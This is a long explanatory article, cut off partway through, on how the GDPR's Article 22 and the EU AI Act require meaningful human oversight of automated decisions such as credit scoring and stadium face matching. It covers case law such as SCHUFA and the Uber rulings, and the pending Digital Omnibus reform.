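# Human oversight of automated decisions under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

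## Automated decisions, human oversight and the two EU laws

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or prepares, such as the refusal of a loan or the withdrawal of a benefit. Human oversight means that people check such a system and can correct or stop it. Two European Union laws require it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018 and restricts the decisions that computer systems may make alone. The AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee the systems it classes as high-risk, a duty that applies from December 2027.

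### A bank and a venue

Suppose a bank uses a model to help decide on consumer loans. An applicant types her income, rent and debts into an online form, and the bank adds her payment history from a credit agency. A model trained on past loans uses this information to produce a score that estimates how likely she is to keep up with repayments. The bank's software then applies a rule that the bank wrote. It approves the loan if the score is above one threshold and refuses it if the score is below a second, lower threshold. A loan officer decides the cases in between after seeing the application, the score and perhaps a note on which inputs affected the score most. If the loan is a mortgage, the decision may determine where the applicant lives.

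People can intervene at three points. Managers set the thresholds before anyone applies, the officer can depart from the score before the bank replies, and an applicant who is refused can complain and have the file reopened. The thresholds shape thousands of decisions, but the managers who set them know nothing about this applicant. The person who handles her complaint does look at her case, but possibly after somebody else has bought the flat. If her score is below the lower threshold, nobody at the bank looks at her application unless she complains.

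A stadium, for example, might ban some troublemakers and keep a watchlist with their photographs. Cameras film the crowd, and software converts each face into a set of numbers and measures how similar it is to each face on the watchlist. When the similarity passes a threshold, the control room receives an alert showing the camera image next to the watchlist photograph. An operator compares the two and either dismisses the alert or sends a guard. The guard can ask for a name and a document, which were not available to the software. If the software produces a false match and neither the operator nor the guard catches it, the stadium throws out a paying visitor who has done nothing wrong. People can intervene when they set the watchlist and the threshold, when the operator compares the images, and when the guard talks to the visitor.

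The European Commission's *Biometrics* page treats cameras in a stadium's walls or ceilings as remote biometric identification if they are used to match visitors' faces against a database without the visitors' active involvement. It excludes a face check at the entrance, even one that looks for banned people, because visitors have to step in front of the camera to get in. The same software with the same watchlist can therefore fall under the strictest rules when the cameras cover the stands, as they do in this example, but outside those rules when they cover the gate.

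The Commission's stadium case concerns footage that staff search after an incident, while the cameras here run live. The category covers both kinds of system, which the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, a reproduction of part of the AI Act's preamble, calls "post" and "real-time" respectively. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*, covers biometric systems only where other EU or national law permits them, so the list does not by itself allow the stadium to run its cameras.

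### The vocabulary

A *solely automated decision* is a decision about a person in which no human had meaningful involvement. *Meaningful human involvement* means that a person with authority, competence, information and time considers the case and can change the result. The bank's refusals below the lower threshold are solely automated, but its decisions in the middle band are not, provided the loan officer actually considers them. The *reviewer* is whoever checks a system's output, such as the loan officer or the control-room operator.

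With a *human in the loop*, a person must act before each decision takes effect. The stadium's operator is in the loop, since no guard moves until he confirms the alert. A *human on the loop* monitors a running system and can step in, but does not have to approve each decision. A bank manager who watches the daily refusal rate and can switch the model off is on the loop. The AI Act's oversight provision, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, contains neither phrase. Its requirements allow both arrangements, because they include the power to override a single output and to halt the whole system.

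The two laws also use different terms for the same company. Under the GDPR, the *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. For the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines two roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. The stadium that buys its software is a controller and a deployer, and the vendor is the provider. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is a controller, provider and deployer.

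A *high-risk AI system* must meet the AI Act's strict requirements, either because it serves a use listed in Annex III or because it belongs to a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device. *Remote biometric identification* means identifying people, without their active involvement and typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Unlocking a phone with a face doesn't count, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner.

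The remaining terms concern how well the checking works. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The *catch rate* is the share of a system's wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and the *false override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that they reject. Suppose the bank's officers review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. If they reject 30 of the 50, the catch rate is 60%. If they also reject 19 of the 950 correct ones, the false override rate is 2%. Either rate means little alone, because an officer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. In ordinary work nobody knows which recommendations are wrong, so the bank can measure the catch rate by placing *seeded test cases*, which contain a known error, among the real cases.

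### What brings each law into play

Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The rule applies to such a decision however simple or sophisticated the technology is, so a neural network and three lines of code can both trigger it, as long as they process personal data and no human meaningfully takes part.

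The AI Act's duties depend on the kind of system and the purpose its provider gives it. In lending, the European Commission lists a system as high-risk if it produces a numerical measure of a person's creditworthiness to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. Because the system need only support the decision, it stays high-risk even if a loan officer makes every decision. It also stays high-risk if a credit agency produces the score and a separate lender uses it. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as translating an application, but this exemption doesn't cover credit scoring. Under the text of Article 6 published by Mishcon de Reya, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and estimating someone's creditworthiness from their personal data is profiling.

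Software refused the applicant whose score fell below the lower threshold, using her personal data and without any human involvement. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so the GDPR's rule applies. Once the high-risk duties take effect, the AI Act will also apply to this refusal, because a credit-scoring system produced it. Complying with one law doesn't excuse the bank from the other. The AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions.

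Small changes to the bank's process pull the two laws apart:

- If an officer with real power over the outcome considers every application, Article 22's restriction falls away, though the rest of the GDPR still governs the data. The AI Act's duties remain.
- If the bank scraps the model and refuses everyone who earns less than €1,500 a month, under a rule that its staff wrote by hand, the GDPR's restriction applies in full. The AI Act probably doesn't, because its definition of an AI system requires software that infers how to produce its outputs.

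Having people who can oversee the system is part of complying with the AI Act. But under Article 22 of the GDPR, having a person make the decision avoids the restriction on solely automated decisions, so a bank has some reason to appoint a reviewer who does little actual reviewing.

### Why legislators wanted a human

The most practical reason for human oversight is that people can correct errors. A model has only its inputs, but a loan officer may notice that the missed payments on file belong to another customer with the same name, and a guard may learn that he is talking to a banned man's brother. Under the AI Act's oversight article, the purpose is similarly to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

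Another reason for human oversight is accountability, because somebody should be able to explain a refusal and answer for it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law partly by saying that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone, such as a job applicant or a benefit claimant, was unfairly disadvantaged. A related reason is the chance to be heard, since an applicant can tell a person facts that the form had no box for.

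Another objection, based on dignity, is that it is degrading for a process that treats a person only as a row of data to decide something important in her life. This objection applies even if the process is accurate. It is harder to link to a particular clause than the other objections, though the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights opens with human dignity.

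These reasons can support different choices about who should review a decision. If a second model caught more of the first model's mistakes than any loan officer could, someone who wants a human only to correct errors should prefer the second model, but someone who thinks the applicant is owed a hearing would still want a human. An officer who listens patiently to everyone and never changes an outcome may offer some dignity but corrects no errors. Catch rates and false override rates are direct evidence of error correction, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone got a fair hearing.

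### From the 1995 directive to the AI Act

The idea is older than modern machine learning. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which Better Regulation reproduces, required member states to give every person a right against certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The processing had to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct, so the legislators had in mind people much like the bank's applicant.

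The directive already contained a version of the right to be heard. When entering into a contract with someone, a company could make such a decision by machine if it granted the person's request. If it refused, it needed safeguards, such as a way for the person to put their point of view.

The GDPR replaced the directive, which had worked through national statutes, and applied directly in every member state. Article 22 also dropped the condition that the processing must evaluate personal aspects, so profiling became only one of the cases it covers. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a book chapter that compares Article 22 with its predecessor in the directive, argues that Article 22 gives stronger protection on its face but questions how much it would change in practice.

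The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text was published in July 2024, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The earlier provisions gave a person a right against a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act makes oversight a design requirement, so the provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it. It also requires that those people be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 of the 1995 directive had no equivalent. If a human took part, the decision was no longer "solely" automated, and the article required nothing more of that person.

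### What applies now and what applies later

The AI Act's oversight duties for Annex III systems, which include the bank's model and the stadium's cameras, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR restriction on solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 | Unchanged |
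| AI Act's original bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Human oversight of Annex III systems, including credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

According to the regulation, the dates were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were late. If a provider follows the standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. The new dates apply even if the remaining standards aren't ready. A lawyers' note, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), says that the legislators chose fixed dates and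 advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

For many systems, the Act's high-risk duties could start even later. A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using its scoring model in November 2027 and does not change the design is therefore exempt. The rule applies to each type and model of system, so a vendor that lawfully sold one unit of its face-matching system before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A stadium could install one of those units in 2029 without taking on the new duties. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

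The GDPR's restriction has no such gap, but its wording may change. EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on a wider reform of the GDPR, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own. The Commission's proposal would change Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal would weaken the test of when automation is necessary. On her reading, a lender that had designed its service around instant online answers could cite that design as the reason a machine has to decide.

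## When the GDPR forbids a decision by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a loan refusal by a bank's software only if the refusal counts as a decision, rests solely on automated processing, and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the applicant. A refusal that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless an exception applies, and even then the bank usually owes the applicant certain safeguards. If any condition is not met, neither the ban nor those safeguards apply.

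### The tests, applied to a loan

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, the paragraph of the preamble that explains Article 22, adds only that a decision may include a measure. The bank's refusal letter plainly qualifies. Whether the score behind the letter also qualifies is a harder question, which the EU's Court of Justice had to answer.

Refusals below the lower threshold and approvals above the upper threshold are solely automated, while an officer decides the cases in the middle band. Article 22 doesn't distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions, so the bank's automatic approvals need a justification too, though few people complain about them.

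A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's rights or legal status, as when an agency withdraws a benefit granted by statute. Refusing a loan probably doesn't, since the applicant had no right to the money. But the refusal is "similarly significant", and Recital 71 gives it as an example, along with online recruitment without human intervention. The national data protection authorities finalised guidelines in February 2018 in which they consider how much a decision changes someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. Most targeted advertising isn't significant enough by these criteria, but the authorities thought it might be if, for example, advertisers keep showing high-interest loans to someone already in financial trouble.

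So the bank needs an exception, and Article 22 offers three: contract, law and explicit consent.

Under the contract exception, the bank may automate a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant. Someone must decide on an application before the bank can lend, but that decision doesn't have to be automated, and the bank already employs officers to decide the middle band. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work as well, but volume can make human review impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice interpreted similar wording elsewhere in the GDPR and held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to that contract. If "necessary"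 means the same in Article 22, the bank will struggle to rely on this exception.

The exception for decisions that EU or national law authorises is no easier to meet. The law must itself contain suitable safeguards, and Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what it might authorise. A general duty on banks to check whether borrowers can repay probably isn't enough, because it doesn't authorise a machine to make the decision.

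That leaves explicit consent, which must be freely given. An applicant who can get a loan only through the model has no real choice, so the bank has to offer an alternative, such as an officer's answer in three days instead of an instant answer from software. This is probably the bank's safest way to automate refusals, but it requires keeping an officer available.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under Recital 71, she should also be able to get an explanation of the decision, and such decisions should not concern a child. All these rights apply only after the refusal.

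Consumer lending now has a wider rule. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be based solely on that processing, so applicants can also use this right if a loan officer looked at the score before turning them down. The directive doesn't cover mortgages.

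The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR lists data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, plus genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. Contractual necessity is not enough. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that reveal such facts indirectly are sensitive too. A bank could therefore trigger this rule by accident if its model uses account transactions, which will include payments to clinics, churches and unions.

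### When the score is already the decision

These tests assume that one company both calculates and decides, but in consumer credit an agency often sells scores to a lender, which acts on them. The Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement in SCHUFA (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a large private credit agency in Germany. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined in general terms how it calculates scores, but it treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only informs its clients, who make the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court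 of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court's answer was yes, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make, perform or end a contract. It went through the same tests as above:

- It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, here the probability that someone will repay.
- Nobody disputed that the calculation was profiling, which SCHUFA carried out by automated means.
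- The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score itself affected the applicant significantly.

The Court seems to have given most weight to the gap in protection that any other answer would have left. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not owe the applicant the information that the GDPR attaches to automated decisions, even though it knows how it produced the score. The lender would owe her that information but generally doesn't have it. A lender could even take the whole chain outside Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the score implied. After SCHUFA, a clerk's signature at the lender no longer keeps the agency's scoring outside Article 22.

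This means the agency now needs an exception of its own. The contract is between the applicant and the lender, and the applicant may never have dealt with the agency, let alone given it explicit consent. The remaining exception is authorisation by national law. Germany had a provision on scoring, section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, and the Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether it authorises such decisions and contains adequate safeguards. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts about whether the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

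The weak point of the judgment is the phrase "draws strongly", which makes the agency's legal position depend on how its clients use its scores. The agency doesn't control that, and the applicant can't see it. SCHUFA responded that its clients had reported that its scores matter but are usually not the sole deciding factor. If that is true of a particular lender, the score it buys may not count as a decision. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score, as the bank in the loan example does with its own model, couldn't make that argument.

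Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning outside credit, to software that the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The service's advisers formally made the final decision, but the court did not accept that this settled the matter. It sent the case back to examine more closely how far the estimate determined the outcome.

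### What an applicant can learn about the logic

Article 15 of the GDPR gives a person subject to an Article 22 decision access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about how far this right extends. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to have an individual decision explained, because the word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding Recital 71. The Court of Justice interpreted the right more broadly on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22.

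A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment or to justify withholding it. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it considered that the agency had already told her enough. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice how much information the agency had to give her.

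According to the Court, CK can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data to reach the result. A general description of credit scoring is not enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the agency cannot simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step in detail. The Court suggested that one way to do this might be to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

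The bank could tell its applicant, for instance, that an officer would have looked at her application if her monthly debts had been €150 lower. This could help her notice that the bank has counted a loan she has already repaid, or decide to clear a debt and apply again. But the explanation is selective, because a lower rent or a higher income might have had the same effect, and the bank chooses which of these to mention. It also does not show whether the model gives debts a sensible weight.

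The judgment also dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had cited as its reason for withholding information. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, if it would endanger a company's business secrets. The Court rejected any such blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must now submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the applicant's right case by case. The applicant might still never see the weights, but the authority or court will have examined them. She must first file a complaint or a lawsuit, which few people will do over a phone contract. The AI Act gives her a separate right to an explanation from the deployer of certain high-risk systems.

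### A ban or a right to object

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether a person has to invoke this right or whether it is a ban. If a person has to invoke it, a bank may refuse thousands of applicants by machine and reconsider only the cases of those who object. If it is a ban, every one of those refusals is unlawful from the start unless an exception applies.

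The provision's wording and placement support the first reading. It sits in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object to data processing. A companion directive for police and criminal courts, which the EU adopted on the same day, expressly requires member states to *prohibit* such decisions, so the legislators evidently could have written a ban into the GDPR if they had wanted one. Tosoni argued for this reading in a 2021 article, *The right to object to automated individual decisions*.

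If Article 22 were only a right to object, its exceptions would make little sense. A company would hardly need explicit consent from someone who could stop the automated decision by objecting. This reading would also give the least protection to people who don't know that a machine decided their case, because they wouldn't know to object.

The data protection authorities read Article 22 as a general prohibition in their 2018 guidelines. The Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA, describing it as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The Court said this in its reasoning, not in its formal answer, since OQ had asserted her rights anyway. But because the Court and the regulators agree, a bank takes a serious legal risk if it waits for objections before checking whether an exception applies.

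### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change the provision as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU laws on data and technology. The package's AI part has become law separately, but the GDPR part has not.

The Commission wanted two changes to Article 22. The first would replace the wording about a right with a rule that a decision with significant effects may be based solely on automated processing only if the contract, law or consent exception applies. The second would let the contract exception apply even if a human could make the decision instead.

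AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the current general ban. That seems too strong for the first change. "Only if" is still a ban with exceptions, which is roughly how the Court had already read the existing text. The new wording would arguably even have ended the debate about whether people must object. But it would lose the language of individual entitlement, which matters symbolically and might matter in court.

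The second change matters more in practice. One argument for it is that a human could take almost any decision that a machine takes. If this possibility alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, which is presumably not what the legislators intended. The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty, and companies that make thousands of small decisions a day can fairly complain that they can't tell how impractical human review has to be before the exception applies.

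At present, the bank has to show that *automation* is "necessary" to conclude the contract. Under the Commission's wording, it would arguably have to show only that a *decision* is necessary, and a lender always needs one. Under the draft recital that accompanies the change, a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, but the recital does not compare those methods with a decision by a bank officer. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that a company could create the necessity through the way it designs its own service, and contrasts such necessity with objective indispensability, the standard from *Meta Platforms*.

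For the applicant below the lower threshold, the bank could then rely on the contract exception and stop offering the three-day alternative. She would keep the right to human intervention, but a person would review the decision only after the refusal, and only if she asked.

In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package as a whole. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they objected to a narrower definition of personal data. The definition also affects automated decisions, because Article 22 applies only if a company processes personal data. If the same dataset counted as personal for one company but not for another, as Domínguez de Olazábal fears,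 every safeguard that relies on the definition would become less predictable.

### What the member states made of it

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped much of the proposal early on. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), found that the change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone from the first compromise text, and welcomed this.

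Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate dated 22 June, goes back to describing Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it keeps the Commission's point about contracts, that the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing".

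The legal effect of a recital is debatable. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, complains that what remained of the Commission's reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, neither of which binds like an article. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital can't override the provision it accompanies. But "necessary" is ambiguous, and courts use recitals to resolve ambiguity. The Court cited Recital 71 in SCHUFA when it read "decision" broadly. A bank could similarly cite Recital 38 to argue for a loose reading of the contract exception and might win.

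Recital 38 would belong to the amending regulation, and European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* points out, about a different clause of the Omnibus, that such recitals do not appear in the consolidated GDPR. A compliance officer who looks up Article 22 there could find its wording unchanged and miss the recital's guidance on how to read it.

Business groups thought the Council had gone too far in undoing the proposal. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) called it a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Some governments had similar worries. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026), Denmark objected to none of the changes individually but was concerned that together they left "not much simplification". These complaints were about the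 package as a whole. Article 22 itself was much less disputed than AI training data and cookies.

The Council did not adopt the June draft. According to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT, the item came off the agenda after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time. AAVIT and DIGITALEUROPE, the European technology industry's lobby group, welcomed the delay.

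The governments finally agreed on a position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, drawing on the privacy group noyb, lists Germany among the supporters. The German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not automated decisions.

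Accounts of the October text don't show whether it kept the sentence about contracts. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions Article 22 among the changes to the GDPR. A full rewrite of the article is therefore unlikely, since both summaries cover smaller matters such as deadlines for reporting data breaches, but a summary could easily leave out one sentence in the preamble. The June draft isn't a reliable guide either, since the text was still changing in September. European Law Blog recounts that the clause on AI and legitimate interests moved from an article to a recital in May and back into an article in September.

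On 24 November, the European Parliament had yet to settle its position for the talks, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), an update by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Rudl expects it in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and cookie provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The Paypers reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser rules, while the centre-left prefers to keep the current ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals.

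In March 2026 the heads of government called for agreement on all pending Omnibus packages before the end of the year. The GDPR part will miss that deadline because Parliament's position is not due until February 2027. Article 22 continues to apply as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

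## When a human's part in a decision counts as meaningful

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can avoid it by putting a person into the process. The GDPR doesn't specify how much that person has to do. WP251, the 2018 guidelines from the national data protection authorities, comes closest to an official answer. The EDPB endorsed the guidelines on the day the GDPR began to apply.

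*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the main passage on this question, under which a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, so it should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

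The authorities' loan example blurs this boundary. In their 2017 draft, they treated a decision as human if a person made it "based on a profile produced by purely automated means". Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, asked them to strengthen the distinction. The final version kept the example but also describes a person who considers other factors besides the machine's recommendation. A loan officer who reads only the score fits the first description but not the second. The second is the safer guide, because an officer who has only a score can do little except follow it.

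Two national authorities have added detail in guidance that does not bind courts. The Spanish guide groups the requirements under authority, training, independence and means. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch authority, offers questions and examples but is not meant as a checklist. The final Dutch guidance followed on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

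### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, because a person without it isn't deciding anything. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer and an inmate who applies for parole. A judge decides using a report that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending, and the officer can't change the prediction or the decision.

Formal authority to overrule a system can also mean little in practice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens imagines a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. In Poland, the public employment service gave its staff a handbook explaining that the software recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely went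 against the software. At the bank, an officer might be allowed to refuse a low-scoring applicant alone but need a manager's signature to approve one, so he could not overrule a low score on his own.

A competent officer should be able to judge a loan application without the model, and should also know roughly how the model reaches its scores and when it tends to go wrong. An officer who doesn't know how the model works would have to redo the whole assessment to know whether to trust it. Few people have both kinds of knowledge in specialised fields such as medicine, so the Dutch draft suggests that a team can share the work. It also cites an Austrian ruling, in the dispute over the jobseeker software, that the employer must train its advisers not to adopt the results uncritically.

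The reviewer also needs the relevant facts, including some that the model never had. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, while a human reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the authorities are keeping someone's address secret. A reviewer who sees only the model's input can spot the misplaced comma but won't know about the appointment. The authority says a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to consider such additional facts.

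The Spanish guide goes further and says the reviewer should be able to know every aspect that shaped the automated result, including how the company collected the inputs and which data are implicit in the model. Hardly any loan officer could meet that standard if it were taken literally. A reviewer's inquiries also have limits, because the GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need, and an applicant may not welcome a phone call about her bank statements.

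Review time is the easiest factor to check with arithmetic. The AEPD gives the example of a person who must review 100 reports of 100 pages every day, or about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day. Neither the AEPD nor the Dutch authority sets a minimum time per case, and the Dutch authority accepts that a decision with milder consequences may need less time.

All this only makes a real review possible. The officer still has to consider the case, and nobody can see whether he does. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a letter to the Dutch tax administration, states that involvement is meaningful if a person's assessment, instead of the computer's, determines the consequences. One way to encourage this is to have officers decide some cases before they see the score, then compare their decisions with it. Another is to give them more options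 than approval and refusal. An officer who used to offer doubtful applicants a smaller loan has less to consider once his screen shows only "approve" and "refuse".

### Uber and Ola

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the drivers lost significant income and had no personal contact with the company. They asked Uber to explain the logic behind the decisions, and the GDPR entitled them to an explanation if the decisions fell under Article 22.

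Uber argued that people had made the decisions to close drivers' accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, recounts that fraud-detection software first flagged suspicious activity, and two members of Uber's risk team then examined the case under internal protocols. A lower court accepted this "human in the loop" argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court regarded the reviews as little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not told the judges what qualifications or knowledge the two employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts.

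Uber, which knew what its risk team had done, lost because it failed to show that the team contributed anything of substance. The court did not establish that the team never opened the files. A bank in the same position would want to produce its officers' training records, their notes on the case, and figures on how often they clear someone the software has flagged.

It is less clear how much a reviewer's failure to speak to the person affected should count in other cases. WP251 doesn't require a reviewer to speak to everyone. But an accusation of fraud often depends on facts that only the accused can supply, such as why a driver cancelled nine trips in an evening. A reviewer may not need to speak to the applicant when a loan refusal is based on payslips and rent.

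The court issued two more rulings on the same day. One concerned Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers, setting fares and calculating average ratings. In the other, WageIndicator reports, Ola drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and the allocation of rides. The court treated several of these processes as automated decisions. No employee reviews each fare the software sets, so the harder issue with fares was whether they affected drivers significantly enough. The court counted Ola's fraud score as an automated decision eight months before the similar ruling in SCHUFA.

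The drivers gained a right to meaningful information about the logic of these systems, which cover matching, fraud detection and pricing, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, a University of Amsterdam event page. Uber was slow to provide this information. In October 2023, according to Eurofound, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in the cases of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

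### Three ways to staff the loan desk

Suppose the bank stops sending automatic refusals and involves a person whenever an applicant scores below the lower threshold. There are 200 such applicants a day.

With minimal human involvement, a bank clerk receives a list of 200 names, with scores and proposed refusals, and signs it. She may be formally allowed to cross out a name, but she knows nothing else about anyone on the list. All 200 refusals are therefore solely automated, and the bank needs an exception for each.

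A more careful clerk working from the same list reads the files of the 20 applicants closest to the threshold, phones two people and approves three loans. Those 20 decisions pass the test, but the other 180 fail because she relied on the score without reading the files. Article 22 protects each applicant separately, so the bank can't use the 20 reviewed decisions to classify the whole process as human.

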